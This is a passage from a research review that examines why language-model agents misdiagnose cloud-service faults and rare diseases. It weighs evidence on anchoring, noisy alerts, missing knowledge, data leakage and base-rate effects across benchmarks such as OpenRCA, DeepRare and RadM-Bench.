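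Kim and colleagues then tried to correct the errors with better prompts, using Claude Sonnet 4 on 70 banking cases. One prompt required an explicit hypothesis for each category of metric. The model then covered causes it had previously left out, such as memory use, but it misread the data about as often as before, and its diagnoses did not meaningfully improve. Another prompt described the common pitfalls, but the model still made the same mistakes after acknowledging the warnings.

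Checks built around specific errors have worked better. *Beyond Fault Localization* added one component that grounds the investigation in evidence and another that verifies the diagnosis. Accuracy rose in every configuration tested, by 3.5 to 35.1 points. This supports the claim that poor handling of evidence causes wrong diagnoses more strongly than a correlation would, though it doesn't separate the effect of anchoring from that of the other errors.

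### Loud signals and quiet ones

Riddell and colleagues also withheld one kind of alert at a time. Removing metric alerts usually made the models 7 to 15 points worse at locating the fault, and removing log alerts made them up to 13 points worse at naming its type. But removing trace alerts often helped, raising the share of fully correct diagnoses by as much as 7 points.

There were many trace alerts, which concern calls between services. The researchers noticed that models concentrated on these calls and ignored other connections, such as which machine a program was running on. The volume of alerts also hid important but rare signals. This explanation comes from reading the investigations, not from a separate experiment, but it fits the improvement in accuracy.

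How often a fault happens is different from how many signals it leaves. A fault that happens every week may leave a single line in a log, while one that happens once a decade may trigger hundreds of alerts. Noise makes faults that leave few signals hard to find, whether they are common or rare.

The same issue affects the label "arbitrary choice of evidence". GPT-5 was instructed to count a choice as systematic if the model started with the earliest, most frequent or most numerous alerts, or with components that had several kinds of alert. A model that rightly pursued a single inconspicuous log message could therefore be labelled as choosing evidence arbitrarily.

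Agents that blame the component that looks most abnormal can fail badly. On OpenRCA's banking system, *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* found that the faulty component was among the candidates in 99% of incidents but had the largest anomaly score in only 8%. Even so, Qwen3-4B, a small model, cited a large score as the reason for its choice in 76% of 640 runs. FoundRoot-14B, a model trained specially for root cause analysis, named the component with the most anomalous metrics in 72% of its first answers. It was right 83% of the time when that component was the true cause and never right when the cause was another component.

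Larger models settle on the wrong cause less often, but they still do it. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 50 of 500 cases and Qwen in 104. Trusting the most prominent anomaly too much contributed to about 21 of Claude's failures (42.0%) and 34 of Qwen's (32.7%). The quality of the input also limits strong models. In *Fault-Free Profiles*, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved only about 10.5% of the OpenRCA cases when given a standard summary of anomalies that didn't show which ones were routine.

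### Evidence that was present but unused

An agent that searches telemetry may fail because it never found the evidence. Gopal and Krishnan ruled this out by extracting the evidence in advance. Half an hour of telemetry is about 2 GB, too much for a model to read, so a program picked out the values that crossed a threshold, such as those in the highest 5% for that metric on that day. GPT-5.2 received the same extract and the same tools for reading logs and traces in every condition of their main experiments.

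They then audited its answers on the 70 faults of one market installation. A second agent, also running on GPT-5.2, received the correct answer, the first agent's reasoning and the extracted anomalies for the faulty component. It tried to build a chain of evidence to the known cause. If the evidence was there but the first agent had drawn the wrong conclusion, the audit recorded a reasoning error. If the second agent couldn't find the necessary evidence either, the audit recorded a gap in the data.

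| Part of the answer | Correct | Evidence present but unused | Evidence not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 33 (47.1%) | 36 (51.4%) | 1 (1.4%) |
| Type of fault | 16 (22.9%) | 46 (65.7%) | 8 (11.4%) |
| Starting time | 31 (44.3%) | 38 (54.3%) | 1 (1.4%) |

By this count, the first agent had enough evidence for nearly every component it got wrong. But Gopal and Krishnan point out that the audit overstates reasoning errors, because an auditor who knows the answer can often build a case for it from evidence that doesn't single it out. For example, the auditor could cite a processor spike that is just as common with a different fault.

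Two site reliability engineers, who keep such systems running, mostly agreed with the audit on a sample of 30 judgments. They had also seen the correct answers, so their agreement doesn't remove the problem. A stricter audit would also ask the second agent to argue for a plausible wrong cause. If it succeeded as often as it did for the correct cause, the evidence would be less decisive than it appears from the table.

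Some individual cases are more convincing. In one, the true cause was heavy disk reads in the shipping service, which had read about 2,410 MB, while the checkout service had read only 15.5 MB. The agent listed shipping as a candidate and noted its "very large fs reads" (file-system reads), but dismissed it because its trouble had started later, and blamed checkout. Since the agent had considered the true cause and the evidence was available, neither a missing hypothesis nor a failed search can explain this miss.

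The preference for the earlier anomaly came partly from the prompt. Gopal and Krishnan had given the agent a five-step procedure with a rule to favor the candidate whose anomalies started first. When they deleted only that rule on the market's other installation, the number of fully correct cases rose from 11 to 19 out of 78, and the median error in the starting time fell from 700 seconds to 34. They suggest that the earliest anomaly was a poor clue because it was often left over from the previous fault.

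This experiment directly changes the suspected cause of the error, so it is more informative than a comparison of runs that happened to differ. But it is a single run, and the gain is just short of conventional statistical significance. The result suggests that researchers should check an agent's instructions before attributing its anchoring to the model.

### Rules mined from past failures

Gopal and Krishnan had a model extract the rules from these 70 audits. For each audit, the model wrote rules that would have led the first agent to the right answer, and cited specific evidence for each rule. A further step merged the resulting 429 rules into 158, covering 15 types of fault. The agent then used the merged rules on the other installation.

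With the mined rules, the agent got 28 of 78 cases fully correct (35.90%), up from 11 (14.10%). It got 19 more cases right but 2 that it had previously gotten right wrong. The improvement was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. As a control, the same model wrote rules using only the names of the faults and metrics, without seeing past incidents. The agent scored 19.23% with those rules. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from studying real failures, although the difference between the mined rules and the control was not quite significant after correction.

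Part of the gain came from undoing the harm done by the five-step procedure. Of the 158 rules, 37 concern when a fault started or how to choose between candidates, and seven of those contradict the instruction to favor the earliest anomaly. Without the procedure, the agent solved 22 cases with no rules and 33 with the mined ones, a gain of 11 cases, compared with 17 in the main results.

As with the disk-read faults, the gain suggests missing knowledge more than a biased prior. But better recognition could also overcome a biased prior, as a higher likelihood ratio does, so the gain alone can't rule out that bias.

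### The first anomaly and the most frequent cause

An agent that anchors on its first hypothesis may anchor on a rare cause. Suppose the first alert an agent opens is equally likely to point to any of ten faults, one of which causes only 1% of incidents. If the agent always stops at the first alert, it will blame the rare fault in 10% of its diagnoses. Because that is ten times as often as the fault occurs, the agent's anchoring would look like base-rate neglect.

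Anchoring would favor common causes if the model's first hypothesis came from its expectations. Kim and colleagues describe agents that examined only processor metrics and never looked at the network. They may have expected processor trouble because it is familiar, or may have started with whatever was easiest to query. The pitfall counts don't show which explanation is right.

Changing the order of the evidence would help show whether an agent anchors on what it sees first or relies on how common the causes are, because only anchoring should make its answer change with the order. Riddell and colleagues did something similar by presenting the alerts either chronologically or grouped by component. The arrangement seldom made a significant difference to accuracy, and different models did better with different arrangements. This is some evidence against a strong effect of order, but average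 accuracy can stay the same even when many individual answers change.

None of these studies varied how common a cause was while keeping the evidence the same. Riddell and colleagues removed most of the natural variation in how often each type of fault occurred. GAIA started with 16,205 injected faults. After discarding overlapping and poorly recorded ones, they cut down the common types and added time-shifted copies of the rare ones, leaving between 16 and 40 cases of each type. This keeps any one type from dominating the scores, but it also prevents the results from showing how accuracy changes as a fault becomes rarer. The experiments give good reason to expect agents to miss causes whose evidence is faint, late or hard to interpret, but they don't directly estimate *a*, the weight on the prior.

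### What past failures can teach about a novel one

The two market installations have the same 15 types of fault, and the mined rules cover all of them. Their success therefore shows that the rules work on new incidents of known types. A new type of fault would have no rule, and the rules for similar-looking faults could lead the agent to the wrong diagnosis.

An experiment in *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* shows how this could happen. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a worked example of a past incident before asking it to diagnose a new one. When both incidents had the same faulty component, the share of correct first answers rose from 16% to 56%. With component names hidden, the share was only 21%, so most of the benefit came from seeing the name. When the example had a different cause, the model copied the example's component name in 44% of answers,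 and accuracy fell to 9%. When a fault is novel, every past example has a different cause. The effect may be smaller in other settings, because a larger model might copy less and a set of rules is less suggestive than a single example.

Some lessons from past incidents could help diagnose any fault, including one nobody has seen before. Two examples are a rule against automatically choosing the earliest anomaly and a record of how the system behaves when it is healthy. On one banking server, the cache memory metric crossed its alert threshold in only 17 ten-minute periods over ten days, and 13 of those fell within incidents. A crossing is therefore worth investigating even if it doesn't match a known fault. To compile such a record, engineers need to know when past incidents happened but not what caused them.

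A record of normal behavior can help an agent find the part of the system that is acting strangely, but it can't supply the name or mechanism of a new fault. The agent would also have to recognize that no known fault fits. Mined rules could help, since an incident that matches none of the 15 descriptions may involve a new fault. These experiments could not test whether an agent would recognize a new fault, because the correct answer was always one of the listed faults.

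## Rare diseases: accuracy as the disease becomes rarer

Medicine is a better field than cloud software for testing over-weighting. Epidemiologists have estimated how common many diseases are, so researchers don't have to rely on frequencies chosen by a benchmark's designers. The correct answers are also often more certain, because most rare diseases are genetic and a laboratory can confirm them. Language models tend to score lower on tests with more of the rarest diseases. But most of these tests leave out common diseases, and the lower scores have several possible explanations besides a biased prior.

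### Scores across test sets

A disease counts as rare if it affects fewer than 1 in 2,000 people. Doctors have described more than 7,000 such diseases, which together affect over 300 million people. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies in which a system based on a language model had to name a patient's rare disease. The studies contributed 19 results covering 39,529 cases, and the pooled top-1 accuracy was 43.3%. Individual results ranged from 19.3% to 82.0%, so the average is a weak predictor of how any one system would do in a hospital.

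Systems with extra help were more accurate than models alone (52.5% against 35.4%). The help was retrieval (looking up outside sources), agents that work in several steps, or fine-tuning (further training on specialized examples). Four papers tested a system with and without help on the same cases, and accuracy was higher with help in all four, by 4.5 to 36 percentage points. More than half of the 19 results came from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and much stronger models have since been released.

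Nguyen and colleagues then looked up the diseases' prevalence in Orphanet, a rare-disease database, and called a disease ultra-rare if it affects fewer than one person in a million. In RareBench, which collects cases from several public sources, 29.3% of the diseases are ultra-rare, and pooled accuracy was 52.0%. In the Phenopacket Store, a collection of published genetic cases in a standard format, 52.8% are ultra-rare, and accuracy was 21.7%. The table also includes other test sets, including two parts of RareBench, and covers only models without help.

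| Test set | Ultra-rare share of diseases | Cases per disease | Top-1 accuracy, models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Rare Disease List | 1.7% | 2.3 | 64.5% |
| RAMEDIS (part of RareBench) | about 5% | 8.4 | 35.5–42.5% |
| RareBench as a whole | 29.3% | 3.7 | 14.6–46.0% |
| MAC Medline | 30.1% | 1.0 | 16.2–19.7% |
| LIRICAL (part of RareBench) | about 45% | 1.5 | 25.7–38.1% |
| Phenopacket Store | 52.8% | 7.2–8.5 | 15.4–23.6% |

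Across test sets, accuracy fell by about 5.8 points for every 10-point rise in the share of ultra-rare diseases. Nguyen and colleagues added this comparison only after their planned ones failed to explain the differences between studies, and they call it exploratory.

### Other explanations for the drop

The 30-point gap between RareBench and the Phenopacket Store is partly due to differences in the systems researchers tested. Two of the six RareBench results came from systems with extra help, which scored 55.9% and 82.0%, while both Phenopacket Store results came from models alone. Without those two systems, the RareBench average is about 44% and the gap shrinks to 22 points.

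The rarity figures are also uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues could match only 49% of the Phenopacket Store's diseases to Orphanet, compared with 91% for RareBench. If the 52.8% ultra-rare share covers only the matched diseases, the share in the whole collection could be from 26% to 77%. Nobody has measured it, but it is probably high because the rarest diseases are the most likely to lack an Orphanet record.

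Test sets with similar rarity can produce very different scores. MAC Medline has almost the same share of ultra-rare diseases as RareBench, yet models alone did much worse on it than the better models did on RareBench. One difference is that each MAC Medline case comes from a separate report and nearly all involve different diseases. RAMEDIS has 624 cases of only 74 diseases, so a model that knows a few of them well can get many cases right. Repeated diseases can't fully explain the difference in scores either, because the Phenopacket Store also has seven or eight cases per disease and its scores are low.

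Leakage is another possible explanation. Many test cases come from published reports or public databases, so a model may have read the cases and their diagnoses during training. Nguyen and colleagues rated all 19 results as having a high risk of bias, and leakage was one of the reasons for 18 of them. The exception was the result on MAC Medline, which consists of case reports from after 2022, so the low scores there might be closer to what models can do with unfamiliar patients. Leakage could also distort the trend in accuracy as diseases become rarer if models had read more of the cases in one set than in another.

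Even with perfect data, a drop in accuracy would not prove over-weighting, because a diagnostician that follows Bayes' rule also does worse on rarer diseases. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a newborn with high blood ammonia, swelling of the brain and weak muscle tone. The true disease was CPS1 deficiency, an inherited failure to dispose of ammonia. The paper's system, DeepRare, ranked OTC deficiency first, which is a more common disease of the same kind. A urine test often distinguishes the two, but the case description did not include its result.

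If OTC deficiency is, say, ten times as common as CPS1 deficiency, the findings fit both equally well, and there are no other candidates, then OTC deficiency has a probability of 91%. DeepRare's first answer was reasonable on these assumptions, but leaving CPS1 deficiency out of all five of its answers is harder to defend.

### Diseases missing from the training data

Models have less text to learn from about a rare disease, so they may lack knowledge of its symptoms. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence on this in *Multimodal Integrated Knowledge Transfer to Large Language Models through Preference Optimization*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on 6,522 patient descriptions. For each patient, a second model, which was also given a photograph of the patient's face, ranked about 520 diseases. The fine-tuning method, called MINT, trained the language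 model to prefer the ten diseases ranked most likely to the ten ranked least likely, with the true diagnosis always at the top of the preferred list.

The researchers then tested the model on 5,980 clinical notes generated from standardized patient records. Some of the notes concerned diseases from the fine-tuning data and the rest concerned diseases that were absent from it. These are the top-1 results:

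| Method | 72 diseases in the fine-tuning data (1,638 notes) | 396 diseases not in it (4,342 notes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Original model with retrieval | 26.5% | 13.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MINT | 47.6% | 7.0% |

MINT was nearly seven times as accurate on diseases included in its fine-tuning as on diseases that were not. Before fine-tuning, the original model did better on the diseases that were not included, so the difference comes from what the model learned in fine-tuning rather than from how hard the diseases were. Retrieval, which gave the original model descriptions of diseases at the time of diagnosis, improved accuracy on both groups. This also suggests that the model lacked knowledge, though the gain was small on the diseases not included in fine-tuning.

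MINT lowered accuracy on the unfamiliar diseases from 11.3% to 7.0%. Missing knowledge does not explain the drop, because the original model correctly diagnosed about 490 of those notes and the fine-tuned model only about 300. Of the 396 diseases, 377 never appeared on the lists used for fine-tuning, either as likely or as unlikely answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method mainly steered the model toward the diseases on the lists. The effect resembles setting too low a prior for all other diseases, but it depends on how often a disease appeared in the fine-tuning data, which may not match how common the disease is among patients.

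Ordinary fine-tuning can have the same effect on larger models. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning*, fine-tuned several models on patient cases. One, MedGemma, improved from 16.4% to 42.3% on held-out cases from a source it had trained on. Another, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fell from 17.5% to 9.6% on rare diseases from a hospital whose cases were not in the fine-tuning data.

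Better access to knowledge also raises scores on the Phenopacket Store, where ultra-rare diseases are most frequent. Most models, alone or with fine-tuning, scored between 19% and 24%. RareSeek-R1, the model that *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) introduces, reached 41.4% with a knowledge graph, a structured record that links findings, genes and diseases. As with the mined rules for cloud failures, this gain does not rule out a biased prior, because better evidence could also overcome one. It does show that, with better access to knowledge, models can diagnose many of the ultra-rare diseases they otherwise miss.

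### A conventional program as a yardstick

Exomiser is a conventional program that geneticists use to diagnose rare diseases. It looks for diseases whose profiles resemble the patient's findings, which are listed in terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of abnormalities. It can also use the patient's genetic data. Because Exomiser doesn't depend on what a language model remembers, its score indicates how much diagnostic information the findings contain.

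*Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2025) tested Exomiser and seven language models on the same 5,213 cases from the Phenopacket Store. The cases covered 378 genetic diseases and had an average of 16 findings each, but no genetic data. A program turned each case into a short text for the language models and matched their answers to a standard list of diseases. The scoring was lenient about subtypes. For example, Bardet-Biedl syndrome has many genetic forms that doctors can't distinguish by symptoms alone, so naming the syndrome was enough.

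| True disease among the | Exomiser | o1-preview (best language model) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 35.5% | 23.6% |
| First 3 answers | 46.3% | 31.2% |
| First 10 answers | 58.5% | 36.8% |

The *European Journal of Human Genetics* published the study in February 2026. By then, the language models it tested, which date from late 2023 to early 2025, were no longer the best available. Several members of the team belong to the Monarch Initiative, which developed Exomiser, but Exomiser and the language models worked from the same findings, and a program scored their answers.

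OpenAI's o1-preview ranked the true disease second to tenth in 13% of cases and left it out of the top ten in 63%. A mild bias toward more common diseases would often push the right answer down the list without removing it. The large share of complete misses is therefore more likely to reflect missing knowledge or failed recall than a mild bias. A severe bias could still produce the same pattern.

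The comparison also favors a method that ignores prevalence. Without genetic data, Exomiser ranks diseases by how well their profiles match the findings, whether a disease affects one person in 10,000 or one in 10 million. Ignoring prevalence does little harm to its accuracy on a collection of published cases, where a disease can have many entries because researchers found it interesting. A language model that correctly preferred the more common of two similar diseases would score lower on such a collection. Reese and colleagues do not report accuracy by prevalence, so it is unclear how much this affects the comparison.

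### DeepRare and the use of earlier cases

DeepRare is the strongest evidence that language models can find rare diseases. A central model, normally DeepSeek-V3, directs a set of more specialized tools and works through a case in stages:

1. It converts the doctor's notes into standard terms for the patient's findings.
2. It searches the web, medical papers and rare-disease databases, and looks for similar patients among 67,795 earlier cases.
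3. It runs two conventional diagnostic programs, asks a language model for its own suggestions, and drafts a list of five diseases.
4. It looks up each disease on the list and judges whether the diagnosis holds. If it rejects all of them, it searches more widely and starts again.

DeepRare's top-1 accuracy averaged 57.2% over seven public datasets, compared with 27.1% for DeepSeek-V3 alone and 33.4% for the best competing system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Zhao and colleagues also compared DeepRare with five physicians who each had at least ten years of experience with rare diseases. DeepRare's first answer was right in 64.4% of 163 hospital cases, while the physicians averaged 54.6%. The physicians could use search engines but, like DeepRare, had only a list of findings and could not examine the patient.

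With genetic data, DeepRare also outperformed Exomiser, by 69.1% to 55.9% on 168 cases from a hospital in Shanghai and by 63.6% to 58.0% on 162 cases from one in Hunan. DeepRare uses Exomiser's output as one of its inputs, so these results show only what a language model can add to a conventional program.

Much of the improvement comes from finding similar patients. GPT-4o alone got one of 40 cases right in one RareBench collection. It got 25 right with access to earlier cases and 29 with the whole DeepRare system. In another collection of 88 cases, where the case bank had few close matches, access to earlier cases did not change top-1 accuracy. Zhao and colleagues removed exact duplicates of the test cases, but other patients with the same disease remained.

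DeepRare was also tested on about 150 patients whose diseases did not appear in its case bank. It raised top-1 accuracy on these patients from 26.1% to 37.3%. This 11-point gain is much smaller than the average of 30 points on the public datasets, but it means that the system can help even without an earlier case of the same disease. The diseases were still not novel, because DeepRare could read about them in databases and papers.

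Three specialists reviewed 200 cases in which DeepRare's five answers did not include the true disease. They attributed 41% of these failures to giving findings the wrong weight. In one example, DeepRare gave too much weight to an antibody that occurs in many diseases and too little to a very low enzyme level that pointed to a specific disease. In another 38.5% of failures, the listed findings could not distinguish the true disease from a near-identical one. Factual errors made up only 2.5%.

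Word associations can lead a model to give a finding the wrong weight. Wang and colleagues describe patients with Cornelia de Lange syndrome, a developmental disorder with characteristic facial features such as joined eyebrows. A model with ordinary fine-tuning ranked hypertrichosis, or excessive hair growth, above the syndrome. The researchers suspect that the word "hirsutism" in the notes was so closely tied to hypertrichosis in medical text that it outweighed the more specific facial features. If so, a familiar association led the model to misread the evidence, not to misjudge how common each disease is.

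### When the choice includes common diseases

DeepRare's main results can't show whether models favor common diseases over rare ones, because all the test patients had a rare disease and the instructions told models to diagnose only rare diseases. Any bias could appear only in choices between rare diseases and even rarer ones.

Zhao and colleagues ran one smaller test that included both 1,227 people with rare diseases and 4,825 who were healthy or had common diseases. They gave DeepSeek-V3 each person's findings and asked it to answer "rare" or "common". It recognized 91% of the rare cases, but only 27% of the people it labeled "rare" had a rare disease. These figures imply that it labeled about 4,150 people "rare", including about 3,000 of the 4,825 without a rare disease.

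The test compares how often a model names a category with how often the category occurs, which the cloud benchmarks did not allow. The result is the opposite of what over-weighting common causes would produce, but it doesn't prove base-rate neglect either. The prompt told the model it was a specialist in rare diseases and did not say what share of the patients had one. A real specialist would expect many rare cases among referred patients, and so would be right to diagnose them more often.

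A smaller classifier that Zhao and colleagues trained for the task did far better. It recognized 86% of the rare cases, and 84% of the people it labeled "rare" had a rare disease. The findings therefore contained enough information for a program trained on 114,934 labeled descriptions to separate most of the patients.

### Hospital notes

Published cases tend to include only the findings that matter, because an author has already selected them. *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead draws its cases from the records of ordinary hospital patients. The researchers used a language model to find mentions of rare diseases in the notes of 1,000 patients, then had four medical students check the results. This left 145 patients with 192 rare diagnoses between them. The same process extracted about 128 findings per patient, while the averages in DeepRare's datasets ranged from 4 to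 19.

Five open-weight models were given the findings and asked to list the ten most likely rare diseases. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked the true disease first for 20.3% of the diagnoses and listed it in its top ten for 40.1%. These models are small by current standards, and none could look anything up. DeepRare's weakest public result, 29%, also comes from hospital records. It was measured on a different set of patients from the same database, on which DeepSeek-V3 alone scored 15%.

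When the models missed a disease, the patient's findings usually matched its textbook description less closely. Eiz AlDin and colleagues still attribute most misses to poor ranking rather than missing information, because nearly every patient had at least one finding that matched the true disease. But one match is weak evidence for a disease, since they also note that a single finding can occur in more than 1,000 rare diseases. When a patient's presentation is unusual, the likelihood ratio for the true disease may be so low that even a perfect reasoner would rank it far down.

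Hospital notes also mix findings from several illnesses. A patient with a rare blood disorder may be in hospital for pneumonia, and many of the 128 findings will then be unrelated to the rare disease. Irrelevant findings can hide the few that matter, as in the cloud experiments, where removing an abundant type of alert often improved diagnosis. The low scores in *MIMIC-RD* are therefore a good reason to distrust results from tidy cases, but they don't measure the models' priors.

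### Failures on common and rare diseases

Zheng and colleagues tested their agent, Deep-DxSearch, on common and rare diseases. It learned through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) when to consult disease guidelines, records of earlier patients and medical papers. Its top-1 accuracy was higher on the rare-disease datasets (52.5%) than on the common ones (42.2%). Models without this training also did better on the rare diseases. DeepSeek-R1 scored 34.0% on the rare diseases and 23.0% on the common ones, and GPT-4o scored 29.4% and 18.8%.

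The common and rare cases came from different datasets, and the official diagnoses for the common ones were less reliable, so these figures do not mean that rare diseases are easier to diagnose. Three physicians reviewed cases in which the official diagnosis was missing from the system's first five answers. They considered that diagnosis debatable in 40 of 108 common cases but only about 15 of 108 rare ones. In the debatable cases, the system's answer may have been as good as the official one.

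The physicians also judged why each diagnosis had failed. The counts are averages over the three of them, so some are not whole numbers:

| Reason for failure | 108 common cases | 108 rare cases |
|---|---|---|
| Debatable official diagnosis | 40 | 15.3 |
| Premature closure | 24 | 31 |
| Missed a key finding | 20 | 15 |
| Failed to separate competing diagnoses | 12 | 18.7 |

Premature closure means settling on a diagnosis without enough evidence, much as the cloud agents did when they stopped at the first anomaly. Zheng and colleagues conclude that poor strategy and reasoning are a bigger problem for rare diseases. The difference between 31 and 24 is weak evidence for this, because a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four with samples of this size.

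The gap may also come from the debatable diagnoses. If we leave those out and assume each failure has one main reason, premature closure accounts for about 33% of the remaining rare failures (31 of 93) and 35% of the remaining common ones (24 of 68). These percentages are approximate because the physicians could name more than one reason. The published counts also don't record which disease the system settled on too early, and in some of the 31 rare cases it may have been another rare disease.

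## Teaching cases and routine hospital cases

Zheng and colleagues took their rare and common cases from different datasets, so they could not tell how much rarity itself affected accuracy. Comparing rare and common diseases from the same source is fairer. RadM-Bench, a set of 720 radiology cases, allows this comparison for both published teaching cases and routine hospital cases. Nearly all models did better on rare diseases than on common ones in the teaching cases, but most did worse on rare diseases in the routine cases when they had only the patient's history.

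### How RadM-Bench works

*A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 360 teaching cases and 360 routine hospital cases. The teaching cases are a random sample from Eurorad, the online case archive of the European Society of Radiology. The routine cases are everyday examinations from 2022 and 2023 at one Chinese teaching hospital. Both sets have 40 cases from each of nine areas of radiology, such as chest and breast imaging. Rare diseases make up 45.6% of the teaching cases (164) and 8.6% of the routine ones (31).

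Ten models that can interpret both images and text listed five diagnoses for each case, from most to least likely. They did this first with the patient's history alone and then with key images that a radiologist had selected. Two radiologists, who did not know which model had written which answer, graded each diagnosis from 0 to 3. A diagnosis gets 1 point for the right class of disease, 2 if it also gives either the location or the cause, and 3 if it gives both. For a patient whose small bowel is swollen because of an inherited deficiency, "angioedema" gets 1 point, "angioedema of the small bowel" gets 2, and an answer that also names the deficiency gets 3.

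The scoring then weights each diagnosis's points by its place on the list, from 1.0 for first place down to 0.2 for fifth in steps of 0.2. The highest weighted result is the score for the case. A complete diagnosis in third place scores 1.8, less than the 2 given for a partial diagnosis in first place. A model that correctly lists a rare disease but ranks it fifth gets at most 0.6, less than it would get for ranking the right class of disease first.

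The models date from 2024 and 2025, and all averaged below 1.5 on both sets. Newer models would probably score higher, and the gap between rare and common diseases may have changed.

### Opposite results on the two sets

On the teaching cases, nine of the ten models scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones when given the history alone. The exception was MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, which scored 0.23 on rare diseases and 0.26 on common ones. With images, all ten scored higher on rare diseases. On the routine cases with the history alone, seven of the ten scored higher on common diseases, and the other three scored 0.01 to 0.03 higher on rare ones. The table shows the mean scores of two of the stronger models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking.

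| Cases and information | o3, common | o3, rare | Gemini, common | Gemini, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching, history only | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Teaching, history and images | 1.04 | 1.26 | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| Routine, history only | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Routine, history and images | 0.76 | 1.15 | 0.76 | 1.20 |

The lower scores on rare routine cases don't establish that the models over-weight common diseases. Routine histories have a median length of 76 words, and unless a history contains something specific, a common disease is the better answer. Under Bayes' rule, scores on rare diseases should be low when the evidence is weak and catch up with scores on common ones as it gets stronger. Gemini followed this pattern, with its score on rare routine cases rising from 0.32 to 1.20 when it received the images. With images, five of the ten models, including all four proprietary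 ones, scored higher on rare routine cases than on common ones.

The other five still did better on common diseases, by 0.01 to 0.34. Two small models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B (0.34) and MedGemma-4B (0.26), had the largest gaps, perhaps only because they are worse at reading images of unfamiliar diseases.

A radiologist had also done part of the diagnostic work by choosing the informative images. All eight models that could process the complete scans at the full frame rate scored lower on them than on the selected images, by 5% to 31%. In a hospital, a model might therefore miss a disease because it fails to find the relevant part of the scan, regardless of how likely it considered the disease beforehand.

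### Why published rare cases may be easier

Doctors select which cases to publish rather than reporting a random sample of their patients. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) write in *MedCaseAgent* that a case report must be rare, unique or clinically significant enough to add to medical knowledge. A rare disease can meet that requirement even if the patient has all the classic signs. A common disease usually needs another reason for publication, such as an odd presentation. A collection of case reports could therefore contain typical cases of rare diseases and atypical cases of common ones, which would make the rare diseases easier to recognize.

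o3's scores fit this explanation. With the history alone, it did about equally well on rare diseases in both sets (0.60 and 0.61), but much worse on common diseases in the teaching set (0.37) than in the routine one (0.58). Its advantage on rare teaching cases therefore came from difficulty with the common ones. Gemini also did worse on common teaching cases than on common routine ones, but its score on rare diseases changed even more. The comparison isn't clean, because the routine histories are about twice as long as the teaching ones, whose median length is 39 words.

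Choosing distinctive cases could also hide over-weighting of common causes, because even a biased diagnostician names the rare cause when the evidence is strong enough. Hospital patients often have less typical findings, and models tended to miss such patients in the notes that Eiz AlDin and colleagues studied.

Other medical test sets contain many rare diseases. *MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026) combined 4,421 cases from medical exams, short case descriptions and published reports. Of the 4,113 different diagnoses, 2,360 (57%) are rare, and only 655 (16%) affect more than one person in 100. A high score on such a collection shows that a model can name rare diseases, but not that it would recognize them among ordinary patients.

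The style of a teaching case could also suggest that the disease is rare, much as the reworded prompt did in the radiology quiz experiment. Wu and colleagues did not tell the models how many cases involved rare diseases, so a model may have assumed different base rates for the two sets.

### Memorized cases

Models may have seen the Eurorad teaching cases and their diagnoses during training. Such leakage also affects the rare-disease test sets. The routine hospital cases were never public. When given images, o3 averaged 1.14 on the teaching cases and 0.79 on the routine ones, and the other proprietary models also did worse on the routine cases. InternVL3-78B, a Chinese open-weight model, did better on the routine cases, averaging 0.75 compared with 0.48 on the teaching cases. Wu and colleagues did not test directly for memorization.

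In another experiment with the same archive, the best models did almost as well on private cases as on the archive's. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs*, gave models the written imaging findings from 1,933 Eurorad cases and 60 private brain scans. GPT-4o listed the right diagnosis among its first three answers in 79.6% of the Eurorad cases and 76.7% of the private ones. Some weaker models dropped further, such as Llama-2-70B, which fell from 47.8% to 31.7%. The private cases were all brain scans, and with only 60 of them the margins of error are large (about 15 points either way for GPT-4o).

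The rare and common teaching cases come from the same archive, so memorization would also have to be stronger for rare diseases to explain why models did better on them than on common ones. Memorization can't explain why five models did better on rare diseases in the private hospital cases once they had images.

The wording of published cases may help even a model that has never seen them. Kim and colleagues point out that the people who wrote the Eurorad descriptions already knew the diagnosis, which may have influenced the terms they chose and what they emphasized. The team discarded 2,894 of the 4,827 cases it first collected because the description stated the diagnosis. Wording is less of a problem in RadM-Bench, where the models received short histories and images but no written findings.

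### Chinese histories and two lists of rare diseases

The teaching histories are in English and the routine ones in Chinese, so language might account for the different results. To test this, Wu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 translate all 360 Chinese histories into English, then reran the ten models. Every model's average fell, nine of them by a statistically significant amount, and o3's went from 0.59 to 0.40. If the models were worse at Chinese, their scores should have risen, so a penalty for Chinese doesn't explain the lower overall scores on the routine histories. The models don't necessarily prefer Chinese, because the translation may have lost information. The comparison also combines rare and common diseases, so it doesn't show whether Chinese terms for rare diseases cause particular trouble.

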